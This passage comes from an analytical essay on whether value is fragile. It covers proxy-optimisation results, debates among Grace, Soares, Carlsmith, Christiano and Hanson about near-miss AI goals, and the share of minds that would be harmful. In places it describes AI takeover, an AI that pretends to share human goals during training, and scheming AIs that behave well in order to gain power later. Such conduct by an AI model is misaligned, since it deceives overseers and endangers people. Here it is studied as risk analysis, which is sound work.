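When both hold, the robot eventually drives utility down to u or lower, however low u is. The first condition is also necessary for such a guarantee. If it fails, a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

The proof starts with the state that scores highest on the proxy among all possible states with utility of at least u. Slightly reducing an unmentioned attribute, which the low floor allows, makes it possible to increase an attribute the proxy does mention. That raises the proxy score, so the highest scores must lie outside the set of states with utility of at least u, and a robot that pursues them will leave that set.

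The first condition is less exotic than it sounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Ordinary diminishing returns can be enough to meet the condition. It holds if each sensitivity falls steadily towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, and the cost of another unit never drops below some positive amount.

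The square-root model also has diminishing returns, but the neglected good in it could not fall below zero. Suppose each of the ten goods contributes −e^(−x) to utility and that amounts can be negative, as when clean air turns poisonous. Dividing the budget evenly gives a total very close to zero. If the optimiser ignores one good, the total depends almost entirely on how low that good can fall. It is about −1 if the good can fall only to 0, about −22,000 if it can fall to −10, and about −485 million if it can fall to −20. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that the outcome is worse than worthless where things can get arbitrarily bad, but the loss may be modest where the good cannot fall far.

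Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If a proxy includes only two attributes and the others fall to zero, the total is at most 14.1. In the simulation, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, optimising for revenue and engagement raises utility at first, so the proxy can look successful for a while, but the gains level off and utility ends up lower than where it began. Utility also ends up lower with every other pair of attributes.

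The result covers only goals that omit an attribute entirely, not goals that include everything people care about but weight it slightly wrong. It also assumes that the robot is left to optimize its goal fully. If the robot can keep the unmentioned attributes fixed, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain for people. People can also revise the proxy at regular intervals, which guarantees improvement up to a point if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. If it might waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

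### The missing nose

Yudkowsky's examples are also omissions, and Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that we can learn much from them about smaller errors. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she replies that human faces could be called fragile on the same grounds, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal. A person writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose. But a system that learns faces from many photographs makes different mistakes, and it almost never generates a face without a nose.

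Grace thinks an AI that learned human values as well as AI systems learn faces might carry them out better than she does. She finds it hard to describe a slight error that would be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little more than it should compared with joy, but it isn't obvious why either would ruin the future. The ten-goods model supports her here, because small errors in the weights reduce value only slightly, even when value is a product.

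Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that he would be reassured when the image a machine scores as *maximally* face-like looked human. Systems of the kind Grace had in mind have two parts, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. A typical image from the generator looks like a person, but finding the image that gets the highest possible score from a recogniser is a different task. When researchers have adjusted images to activate parts of a recognition network as strongly as possible, the simplest methods have produced noise and strange fine patterns instead of recognisable objects.

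Defenders of the face comparison answered that nobody uses a face generator in this way. One of them set the generator's random inputs to zero, the most probable setting, and got an ordinary face. A critic responded that the typical output is irrelevant if the aim is to find something outstanding. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to recognise excellence, not just a supply of typical essays. A system could aim for quality while staying close to typical examples, but it would give up some quality, and the best futures may be very unlike the present.

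The disagreement is about what it means to have values. If a mind imagines every possible future and picks the one its internal scorer rates highest, an error anywhere in the scorer is dangerous, because the search will find it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that minds have to work like this. People who want a good relationship want the relationship itself, and their sense of whether a relationship is good helps them choose among the plans they happen to consider. They do not search for whatever would trigger that sense most strongly.

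Another difference is that people recognise faces almost perfectly but judge whole futures much less reliably. Training data could include futures that look wonderful but are awful, and a system that learned from human judgements would learn the mistake too. An AI could also learn an accurate model of what people value without caring about those values. Grace accepts a version of this worry, that training might produce a machine that understands its situation and pretends to share our goals while having others, which could be very far from ours. But in that case the error isn't slight, so whether value is fragile to slight errors matters much less.

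Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or don't apply to a slightly different version of the case for catastrophic risk. This objection would not affect at least one such version. If developers are so bad at giving AIs goals that they miss even a wide range of acceptable goals, it matters little how much harm a small error does. Fine-tuning experiments on language models offer some evidence about how far off developers are.

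### Which errors count as small

Turner thinks much of this debate is confused because value fragility measures how sensitive an outcome's worth is to a small change in something else, given a starting point and a process that leads from there to the outcome. The question "Is value fragile?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies what changes and what the process is.

One way to specify the change is to require that two utility functions never differ by much. Suppose U differs from V, the correct one, by no more than ε on any outcome. Let u be the best outcome according to U and v the best according to V. Then

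V(u) ≥ U(u) − ε ≥ U(v) − ε ≥ V(v) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the functions differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because U ranks u at least as high as v. So an optimiser that pursues U loses at most 2ε, however strong it is. Turner mentions a similar limit on the loss at each time step, though these losses can add up over a long period. If "slightly different" means close on every outcome, a small error cannot lose everything in a single choice of future.

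Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is not close to us in this sense, because it gives an endlessly repeated experience a vastly different score than we do, even though its list of values may differ from ours by only one entry. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes the related point that two futures that seem similar to an AI may seem completely different to a person, and that nobody knows how to write down the human notion of similarity. Rohin Shah, a machine learning researcher, answered that systems can learn such notions from data, as they do for images. Wentworth agreed that they might learn a human-like concept of a tree, but he did not expect the same to hold for values and thought we would have no reliable way to check.

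Wentworth also suggested a simple model. Near the best outcome, a change of size dᵢ in direction i reduces value by roughly ½λᵢdᵢ², where λᵢ is large for the things people care about most. If one direction has λ = 0.01 and another has λ = 100, a change of size 1 reduces value by 0.005 in the first and 50 in the second. An optimiser that errs only in the first direction does little harm. Wentworth said the model has many problems. One is that it describes only outcomes close to the best one, whereas the alarming examples are all far from it.

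Turner's other requirement, the process, matters just as much, because the same slightly wrong goal can be fatal in one system and tolerable in another. An AI that picks the highest-scoring plan will exploit any flaw in its goal. A *quantiliser* instead picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the plans that an ordinary process might produce. If the ordinary process has one chance in a million of choosing a disastrous plan, the quantiliser has at most one in 10,000, however badly its goal misjudges disasters.

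Grace also asked whether the AI would take over suddenly. If it does, nobody can correct its mistakes. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can still modify them, the outcome depends on how strongly the errors push the world off course compared with how quickly people push back. Many agents, including companies and individuals, already have somewhat bad values, and laws and social pressure keep most of them within limits. Critics answered that these limits work partly because no existing agent is much stronger than all the others. Both sides could agree about how bad a given goal would be if an unopposed maximiser pursued it, and still disagree about what will happen.

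### Doubts about the paperclip picture

Carlsmith worries that people's intuitions about fragility come mostly from imagining a paperclip maximiser. Its goal is so unlike ours that even a mild effort to pursue it produces little that people value, so the example can't show what happens when goals differ slightly.

The example also makes several assumptions that need not hold for other minds. A paperclip maximiser's utility is linear in resources, so the billionth tonne of steel is worth as much to it as the first. A different agent might get 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of matter and need whole galaxies only for the last 1%. The paperclip maximiser also cares equally about all times and places, while another agent might care only about the next few years. Its goal has a single component, whereas an AI could have many goals that interact in complicated ways, as people do.

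An agent with many goals would not necessarily produce a good future. People might value none of those goals, or the agent might get more utility by neglecting the ones they do value. Paperclips are also a misleading example because they make monotony look like the problem. Carlsmith points out that the digits of pi never repeat, but a universe full of them would be no better.

Carlsmith is not confident that every sophisticated mind will become a maximiser of a utility function over outcomes. An agent may value some things about its own conduct, such as keeping promises or not using force. Such agents don't fit well into a picture where each agent pushes the whole universe towards its favourite state.

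His alternative example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what these mean. Suppose it thinks it has helped people whenever they feel satisfied. For most requests, such as fixing a program or planning a journey, it will act just like an AI with the right idea. But if it controlled a civilisation, it might change people to make them easier to satisfy. It is unclear how much power it would need before the difference became serious. Carlsmith thinks extreme optimisation probably plays an important part in making such similar goals lead to different outcomes, but nobody has worked out how extreme it must be, or which differences between goals it would affect in this way.

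### Near misses and distant goals

The debate about noses concerns values close to human ones. The claim that almost all possible minds are repugnant is mainly about values far from ours, such as those of Bostrom's example AI that wants only to count grains of sand. The two questions need separate arguments, because values close to ours could be harmless even if distant ones are disastrous.

In the earlier model of a hundred yes-or-no features, each with an even chance of being right, near misses make up very little of the whole space. Suppose Grace is correct about them, and any system with at most ten errors leads to a wonderful future. Acceptable systems are then far more common than if every feature had to be right, but they still make up only about 1.5 in 10¹⁷ of the total. Most systems in this model have between 40 and 60 errors, so the share that is acceptable depends mainly on whether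 futures shaped by systems like those have substantial worth.

The claim that almost all possible minds are repugnant therefore requires that goals far from human values lead to worthless outcomes. Turner gives a simple argument for this. Even a fairly good world by human standards uses resources that have many other uses, and most goals are best served by one of those other uses. The argument doesn't depend on how precisely anyone specifies human values, but it does assume that the optimiser wants those resources, as a paperclip maximiser would.

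For that reason, Carlsmith's doubts about the paperclip picture threaten "almost all" more than Grace's objection does. An agent that wants one particular rock to stay where it is has values nothing like ours, but it can get what it wants whether people flourish or don't exist, so fulfilling its values doesn't make the future worthless. Bostrom's point about the agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips partly answers this, since even a modest goal can give an agent some use for more resources. But it doesn't apply to agents that stop when they are confident enough, or that care only about the near future. How common such agents are depends on the measure, and nobody has shown that they are rare on every reasonable measure.

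Fragility close to human values matters when we ask what people will build, because developers aim at something people want and miss by some distance. If near misses are fatal, even careful developers will probably fail. But a rough aim may be good enough if most near misses are harmless, even if acceptable minds make up only one part in 10¹⁷ of mind space.

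## What "repugnant" means, and to whom

"Repugnant" has so far meant outside the acceptable set A, which puts a universe of paperclips in the same class as a universe of torture. *Varieties of Doom* similarly criticizes the word "doom". People use it both for outcomes less bad than death and for outcomes worse than death, so they seem to agree about the future more than they do.

At least four verdicts on a mind's values are possible:

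- *Valuable though alien.* People would never have thought of wanting this future, but they would be glad of it if they understood it.
- *Worthless.* The future is no better and no worse than empty space.
- *Harmful as a side effect.* The mind doesn't want anyone to suffer or die, but they do because of how it gets what it wants.
- *Abhorrent in itself.* The mind wants the suffering, so the future gets worse the more it succeeds.

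| Mind | The future it wants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Paperclips, and nobody to use them | Worthless, and harmful as a side effect |
| Civilisation of intelligent octopuses | Art, science and daily life of an unfamiliar kind | Valuable though alien, for most people |
| Mind that fills space with identical bliss | One perfect experience, repeated everywhere | Disputed |
| Sadist | Victims who stay alive to suffer | Abhorrent in itself |

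The paperclip maximiser is repugnant both because the future it creates is worthless and because creating it kills people. People disagree more about a future filled with bliss. Yudkowsky treats a single experience repeated for ever as a standard example of ruin, while a classical utilitarian may consider it the best possible future. Carlsmith says several of his friends endorse futures like this, or ones in which everyone lives inside a pleasant illusion.

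The octopus example comes from an argument among readers of *Value is Fragile*. One objected that evolution tends to produce animals with something like pleasure and pain, and that a world shaped by such animals would have more worth than a heap of tiny paperclips. Anyone who denies this has to say which of our ancestors were the first to have worth. Another reader answered that once humans are extinct, nobody is left to value anything by human standards, so what the octopuses do is irrelevant. A third imagined a switch that decides whether an octopus civilisation arises after humans die out, and would have given something up to turn it on. The switch is a fair test because membership of A depends on how people would judge a future, not on whether they would be there to see it.

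### The mind, its life and its future

The argument is about the future a mind would make. Whether the mind itself matters morally, and whether its life goes well, are separate questions. A man with vile ambitions still has a claim not to be tortured. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser might enjoy making paperclips, so its life could be good and destroying it could be a real loss, even though nobody should put it in charge. A machine that feels nothing has no life to go well or badly, but it could help to build a wonderful future.

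If the maximiser enjoys its work, the future it makes isn't quite worthless, because the enjoyment counts for something. But that enjoyment may not last. In a parable by Soares, an AI fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. It then has itself dismantled, leaving the shows to go on without an audience, because keeping a mind around is not the most efficient way to get more shows.

### Worth compared with what?

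An acceptable future has to contain "substantial worth", which could mean either much more worth than an empty universe contains or a fair share of the worth that was possible. A future can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose an empty universe scores 0, the best human future a million and the octopuses' future a thousand. The octopuses' future would be far better than nothing, but it would waste 99.9% of the possible worth.

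Soares graded futures on a seven-step scale, from a strong utopia with at least 95% of the possible value down to a strong dystopia about as bad as physics allows. His rough guess was that a randomly chosen alien species, given full control and a chance to reflect, would on average do a lot better than an empty universe but orders of magnitude worse than ordinary humans who never built a superintelligence.

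The claim that almost all possible minds are repugnant is therefore easier to defend if the standard is a large share of the best possible future's value. But the claim is then also less alarming, because people would be glad to have many of the futures that fail this standard.

### How common each verdict is

"Worthless" is the sense of "repugnant" that most plausibly applies to almost all capable minds. A measure that favours short descriptions gives the most weight to goals like making the universe as black as possible, which have nothing to do with anyone's life. The main exceptions are minds that want little and leave the rest of the world to others, such as one that only wants a rock to stay put.

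Someone who expects machines with random goals to be repugnant need not think the same of minds that evolved. Soares expects many more alien species to resemble strange "brethren" than paperclip maximisers, though he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong. He thinks the most common kind of alien species may have a fascinating civilisation but no conscious experience, and he finds it plausible that people would on reflection prefer such a civilisation to an empty universe.

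A mind without malice could still kill people or make them suffer as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Many simple goals would lead a mind to want all available matter, and such a mind will kill people to get it. Whether it would also cause suffering is less clear. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way of doing so. A superintelligence that needed vast numbers of worker programs might therefore build ones that feel pain. It might also run detailed simulations of people or of evolution for research, and the creatures inside could suffer as much as real ones.

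Sotala and Gloor say that an indifferent superintelligence would probably create many programs that suffer if very simple programs can suffer, but that programs that suffer may be rare if suffering requires a particular kind of model of oneself. Soares expects consciousness to be rare in machines because he thinks human consciousness came from accidents of our history. He gave about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of several hundred unrelated superintelligences would be conscious. No theory of consciousness is good enough to settle this, so nobody can say whether most minds indifferent to us would leave a dead universe or one full of suffering.

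Minds whose goals are abhorrent in themselves are almost certainly a small minority. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, wrote that most simple utility functions imply a universe that "merely kills us". He used *hyperexistential risk* to mean an AI whose outcome is worse than quick extinction followed by paperclips. Far fewer goals lead to such an outcome, because the AI has to single out particular terrible outcomes. A sadist needs a victim who can suffer, so its goal has to specify what suffering is, while a goal about blackness or paperclips doesn't.

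### Why the worst futures lie close to the best

Take V, the full statement of human values, and put a minus sign in front of it. A mind that maximised −V would look for the future that people would hate most. Its goal takes hardly any more space to write down:

K(−V) ≤ K(V) + c

Here c is the small number of bits needed for the instruction to reverse the sign. Under the measure 2^-K(U), a mind that exactly opposes human values is therefore about as common as one that exactly shares them. If human values are complex, both are extremely rare.

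The two goals are also close in design, because one small error would turn a friendly AI into a hostile one. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that should add 17 and 17 to get 34, but is built almost the same way as one that gets −34. For ordinary errors, he thinks prevention is probably the best we can do. But fates worse than death are both narrow targets and extremely bad, so he would rather keep an AI's design far from any that could produce them.

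He considers giving the AI the goal U = V + W, where W says that the worst thing in the world is a sheet of paper bearing a certain meaningless string of characters. If a stray error flipped the sign of U, the AI would cover the universe with these sheets, which is no worse than paperclips. He rejects the idea because an intelligent AI would see that the sheets are a danger only because U includes them, and would remove W from the goals of its successors. For early systems, he prefers never to write out V in full, and above all to leave out the parts about what people consider worse than death. Reversing the sign of such a system's goal would not make it pursue any of those things.

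Another abhorrent goal, "as much pain as possible", is probably far shorter than −V and so would have far more weight. But "as much pleasure as possible" should be about equally short, so a simple measure would give the two about equal weight. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that even a slight bias towards kindness could leave a universe with more pleasure than pain, if both take the same energy to produce. Minds drawn at random don't have that bias. One would expect about as many of them to maximise pain as pleasure, and many more to care about neither.

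Less extreme errors can also be terrible. Sotala and Gloor discuss *flawed realization*, in which a superintelligence gets human values mostly right but with a flaw that drastically changes the result. They mention that people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women "improper" dreams. An AI that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to concerns like this one, or to the human taste for punishment. Another might care about humans but not about the pain of any other creature it made. Sotala and Gloor conclude that small changes to a recipe for utopia could lead to much more suffering than a completely different goal would.

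Soares agrees that sharing some of our concerns makes the value of a mind's future more variable. Beings that evolved to be conscious are more likely to have goals that involve consciousness, so they can produce both the best and the worst futures. He guesses that the overlap does more good than harm on average, and he puts the chance of a future about as bad as physics allows at close to zero. If he is right about the variation, the worth of futures varies enormously near human values and settles near zero far from them, rather than falling steadily with distance.

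### Is it only prejudice?

Humans have often called other humans' ways of life worthless and later felt ashamed of it. People who condemn alien values may be making the same mistake. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for many years, attributes part of the fear of AI to prejudice, since some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind. He attributes another part to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse.

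This objection reflects *cosmopolitanism*, a tolerance of beings and ways of life that seem strange at first. Yudkowsky shares this outlook. In *Cosmopolitan value* (2017), he notes that an alien civilisation might at first seem completely bizarre, and that people may come to value more than they do now if they learn more and think longer. A cosmopolitan can therefore accept the octopuses without hesitation, but can reject paperclips only if they would still seem worthless after such learning and thought.

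Soares makes the same defence at greater length. He says he would count it as a win if strange minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could barely understand, but he thinks nobody would be having any fun with the AIs he expects. He also argues that tolerance is itself a human value. In one of his parables, humans meet a horde of ants who would happily kill them all and lay eggs in their corpses, but who trade because the humans are too strong. The humans wish the ants well, but this doesn't make the ants wish them well. A mind without cosmopolitan values wouldn't acquire them just by being clever, so treating all minds as equally good would let the intolerant ones decide what happens to everyone else.

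Tolerance is also compatible with caring about results. Soares imagines that the ants are about to wipe out a gentle species that has no advanced technology. A cosmopolitan would care about both species and would bargain with the ants to protect the weaker one, but would not agree to value the weaker species less as a compromise with the ants.

Christiano thinks this misses the best version of the objection. Paperclips are sterile and dull, which makes people's tolerance look foolish. He finds that the example loses its force if "paperclips" stands for some strange thing that means nothing to us but comes from the same jumble of arbitrary desires as our own goals. Our positions could have been reversed, and we wouldn't want the AIs to insist that only their desires count. We also benefit because our ancestors' values didn't last forever. On this view, we can owe AIs some consideration even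 if their goals don't resemble ours and they aren't cosmopolitan.

Soares had written the parable of the puppet shows to answer this. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so the shows are neither simple nor repetitive, yet they still seem worthless. Christiano suspected that the story works mainly because the AI's goals still sound silly and because it burns everyone alive to achieve them. This is a fair criticism, but the shows still have no audience. Cosmopolitans can welcome strange pleasures and projects only where somebody has them. If somebody does, the charge of prejudice has force, and "worthless" may be a mistake that people would correct if they knew more.

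### A trillionth part of kindness

A mind with alien goals might still use some of its resources to help the people it finds. Christiano defines *kindness* as caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and helping them get what they want, and he measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on this. He thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. An AI that spent even a trillionth of its resources this way might let people live.

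Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. At around 100 billion stars each, these contain at least 10^18 stars, so a mind that left people only a trillionth of them would still leave at least a million. People would lose almost everything they could have had, but would still have far more than they have now. Such a mind is inside A if the standard is an empty universe, and far outside it if the standard is the best possible future.

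Christiano has several reasons to think slight kindness could be common. The one intelligent species we know has it. A small amount is so slight a disadvantage that selection hardly acts against it. A mind with many messy preferences also has many chances for one of them to be kind. He denies that kindness is a human peculiarity that we notice only because we have it, like a taste for ice cream. Any evolved species that builds an AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, so the question doesn't depend on what humans are like.

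As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky disagrees because he thinks human kindness depended on a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their inability to keep exact accounts of them. Aliens would seldom share these accidents, and machines almost never would. Christiano replies that a long list makes kindness in other minds more likely. If ten separate causes each added a little kindness in humans, other minds will probably have causes of their own, and the sum of many independent causes is rarely extreme. He adds that machines learn by imitating people who are kind, and that training rewards them for at least appearing kind. He accepts one argument that machines could differ, which is that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AIs as they get smarter. This could remove kindness if it were a disadvantage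 in training.

Soares answered that "helping weak agents get what they want" covers many different things. An AI could grant every wish, in which case only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It could act on what people do, on what they say or on what they would want after long reflection. If it found a baby, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares doubts that even humans have the simple kind of concern Christiano describes. He thinks we would teach a young alien species the meaning of friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. He also thinks most ways of caring about weak agents would not keep us alive and well, so even an AI that cared slightly about us would have to do so in one of a narrow range of ways.

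Another participant added that an AI might prefer to be kind to minds that could exist rather than to those that already do. It might replace us with creatures it found more deserving.

Christiano replied that an ordinary person who wants to help someone asks them first, and stops if they object to being killed. Helping is mostly a matter of respecting other people's choices, which doesn't require a theory of what they would want on reflection. Christiano's argument is stronger here. Soares showed that there are many ways to misunderstand help, but most of his cases involve a helper who ignores objections or gives people too much power at once. A cautious helper can leave people alone, which is much less demanding. Soares did shift somewhat towards thinking there is at least a one in a thousand chance that a random hostile AI would keep people around and change them.

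A mind that cares slightly about people also won't necessarily give them a slight share of its resources. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips plus a tiny constant times human welfare, and that both grow in proportion to the matter it uses for them. It will use all its matter for whichever adds more utility per tonne, usually paperclips. If its utility is instead (1 − w) times the logarithm of the matter it uses for paperclips, plus w times the logarithm of the matter it uses for people, then people get exactly the share w. So whether slight care helps anyone depends on whether the mind gets diminishing returns from the other things it values.

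A takeover still looks dangerous. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thinks handing over the universe would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. The disagreement is about whether indifference has to be total, and nobody has good evidence on how often it would be.

### Hanson's descendants

Our own descendants may also have values we would hate. Hanson takes this as a reason to doubt that AIs are a special case. According to Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson argues that human values have changed dramatically over history, mainly through competition, accident and changes in technology and society, and less through people reasoning their way to better ones. If this continues, future humans will have values very different from ours, with or without AI.

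In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson lists the main differences between an AI that suddenly takes over and the descendants he expects by default. The AI comes from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, it changes much faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the material matters so much and finds such fast change implausible. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he goes further and says that future AIs are literally our descendants, so fighting them because they are strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake.

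Hanson's evolutionary point is weak. Evolution gave people many desires that don't serve reproduction, and a person who would be sorry to see those desires vanish isn't making a mistake about biology. A paperclip maximiser would also be our descendant in his sense. His stronger point is that people who would resist AI values because of their content should, to be consistent, worry about distant human values as well.

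People disagree about how far human values can drift. In a dialogue in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja suggests that a core of human values, such as happiness, has hardly changed, and that biology keeps people from valuing just anything. Robin answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how plastic people are. Both could be right about the past. Anthropologists have only studied societies of people with human brains, so even great variety among those societies can't show that drift has no limits. But people may one day redesign their brains, and then biology would no longer limit how far values drift.

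Carlsmith also thinks Hanson's comparison leaves out much of what people fear from AI. Laws and customs now protect the old from the young, but it is an open question whether they would still protect humans from violence if AIs had most of the hard power.

### An even deeper atheism

If Hanson's point holds for our descendants, it may also hold for our neighbours. Carlsmith takes this thought to its conclusion in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, where "atheism" means refusing to trust any power outside oneself to make the future good. Yudkowsky distrusts nature and machines in this way but still trusts human hearts, and Carlsmith asks what justifies that exception.

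The Goodhart argument for fragility leaves open how different two goals must be before strong optimisation for each leads to very different outcomes. People's moral views also diverge at extremes. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, observes that moral systems agree about everyday matters because people built them to fit the same everyday judgements. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with drugged rats, and some religious views recommend endless hymns in giant cubes of precious stone. Even utilitarians might disagree with each other. If each has a slightly different idea of perfect pleasure, one will want "hedonium-1" and another "hedonium-2", and by the strictest version of fragility each will find the other's universe nearly worthless.

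Selfishness makes disagreement worse. Two complete egoists with exactly the same kind of desire can still disagree about everything, because each wants good things only for themselves.

Carlsmith also applies one of the explanations for bad AI goals to people. Soares expects the first AIs to have tangled drives, with final values that depend on how they resolve their own contradictions. Yudkowsky adds that the world corrects false beliefs, because predictions based on them fail, but doesn't correct goals in the same way. Carlsmith points out that human minds are tangled too, and that people also resolve their contradictions without outside correction. The argument might then condemn everyone else, and eventually even oneself at any other time, because reading a book or falling in love might change one's values slightly.

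Carlsmith doesn't hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans, even with absolute power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, something must keep small differences between people from being disastrous, and it might do the same for some AIs.

People's values may converge once they have thought long enough and know the relevant facts. One defender of this hope predicted that extrapolating his wishes alone would give the same result as extrapolating everyone's, since he would want everyone's wishes to count and his selfish desires would need hardly any of the universe. That is plausible for someone who already wants to share, but a committed egoist might reach a different result. Carlsmith calls general convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If reason alone produced it, AIs should converge on the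 same values too.

Humans have similar genes, brains and upbringings, and AIs may not. This shared psychology is the only escape that favours humans in particular, and it is surely part of the answer. But classical and negative utilitarians share all of this, and often their social circles and reading too, yet they want opposite futures. Similar brains help only if they produce similar judgements about extreme futures, which people have never had to live in.

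If Dai is right that most human desires don't grow with the resources available, people could satisfy their selfish desires with some of those resources and leave the rest for desires they share with others. Carlsmith asks whether an AI's desires could be satisfiable too. If so, an AI could have goals quite unlike ours and still leave resources for us.

*Sharing of resources.* People have never needed identical utility functions to live together. Laws and checks on power have meant that they rarely learn what their neighbours would do as dictators. To Carlsmith, the problem therefore seems to be less about values and more about the balance of power. A balance among agents who are all indifferent to us wouldn't help, so agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but they don't need to rule.

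A reader of the essay supported this with an argument about population growth. If adding agents with different values were always bad for us, we should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, since each person would have more relative power. Hardly anyone does. New people trade, invent and cooperate, and the reader argued that AIs slightly smarter than humans might do the same, unless they were warlike or formed a coalition against us. The comparison works less well for agents so strong that we have nothing to offer them.

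How good an outcome seems can depend heavily on the standard of worth used to judge it. Suppose 8 billion people divided 10^18 stars equally, and each found everyone else's share worthless. Each person would have 125 million stars but would consider more than 99.99999998% of the universe wasted.

Carlsmith's challenge shows that "humans" in the definition of A may not stand for a single judge, but it doesn't refute the claim that almost all possible minds are repugnant. Suppose each person has a separate set of acceptable minds, and each set covers 1.5 parts in 10^17 of the space, the figure from the earlier example in which 90 of 100 features had to be right. Even if no two sets overlapped, 8 billion of them would cover only about one part in 10 million. Almost every mind in this space would be repugnant to everybody, and most people would also be repugnant to one another. Repugnance in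 this sense would then be a poor reason to treat a mind as an enemy, since nearly everyone we know would be repugnant to us too.

### If there are moral facts

Human judgement is the standard for all of these verdicts. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, people could get them wrong even after long reflection. The relevant set would then be the value systems that lead to futures that are in fact good, and it might be larger or smaller than A.

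Suppose that pleasure is the only good and that repeating it doesn't reduce its value. Then the mind that fills space with identical bliss would make the best possible future, even though many humans would find the mind repugnant and its future pointless. Or suppose that the pain of every animal matters exactly as much as our own. Then a future that nearly all humans approved of might be dreadful, and human values would not be among the good ones.

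Neither case makes good minds common under a simple measure. If the correct goal takes 1,000 bits to specify, its weight is only about 2^-1,000, though this is far more than the weight of a million-bit goal. Good minds would be a large share of capable minds only if many other goals also led to good futures, or if learning the moral facts changed what capable minds want.

Moral facts would also make cosmopolitan tolerance riskier. One reader who believes in such facts discussed aliens who want to eat babies for its own sake. A cosmopolitan might feel bound to give their wish some weight, but the reader argued that nobody has any reason to want this, so the aliens are unreasonable even if no argument would persuade them. The same standard could count against us, since a human who finds the aliens' music ugly may be failing to appreciate something of real worth.

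Soares denies that any value system is "written in the stars", and adds that finding one there wouldn't give people a reason to adopt it. If the sand on some planet happened to spell out a utility function, we would have no reason to follow it. A moral realist can accept this and still reject the comparison, because a moral fact, unlike a message in the sand, is supposed to give everyone a reason to act.

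According to *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), Bostrom's 2024 notion of alignment does not limit an aligned AI to preserving "human" values, let alone those of one culture. By a standard like this, a mind could fall outside A and still be the sort people ought to build.

If Soares is right and there are no such facts, then "repugnant" always means repugnant to someone. One of his characters says humans must look like monomaniacs to a paperclip maximiser, because we would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations without using even one for paperclips. The maximiser would also find almost all possible minds repugnant, including ours.

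## From a share of the space to a probability about the AI we build

Nobody who builds an AI draws a mind at random. The share of mind space that is repugnant, claim (a), therefore bears on what people will build, claim (b), only through the process that picks out one mind and leaves the rest. If the process produces each mind m with probability P(m), then

probability of an acceptable AI = sum, over all minds m whose values lie in A, of P(m)

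This probability equals the share of acceptable minds only if P happens to match the measure used to count them. Any other process can give a much higher or lower probability.

A participant in a 2026 online discussion of counting arguments gave the example of animals with legs. Of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce an organism at least as clever as a mouse, the participant supposed, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or some other thinking tissue. Clever animals with legs, such as dogs, crows and people, are nonetheless common because evolution doesn't sample genomes evenly. An animal that can walk to its food leaves more offspring than a blob does, and each generation starts from the genomes that survived the last one.

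Selection has to keep favouring legs, though. Dolphins are much cleverer than mice, and their ancestors lost their hind legs after moving into the sea. Knowing where a clever animal's ancestors lived helps us guess whether it has legs, but counting legless genomes doesn't. The participant concluded only that we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that leave us alive, and that we can't find out by counting the alternatives.

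Another participant defended the count, arguing that only a tiny fraction of the settings that would turn a language model with a quadrillion layers into a superintelligence would make a friendly one, unless someone used a great deal of specific information to choose them. But training data supply a great deal of specific information, much of it about people. The participant then gave admittedly made-up odds of a friendly result: one in 10^9999 for a random network, perhaps 20% for one trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. On these numbers, nearly all of the chance of a friendly superintelligence comes from training.

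### Counting the schemers

The best-known argument that uses a count to make a prediction about trained AIs concerns *scheming*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training to further some longer-term goal of its own, typically because good behaviour will help it gain power later. Carlsmith's report on scheming contains two versions of the argument.

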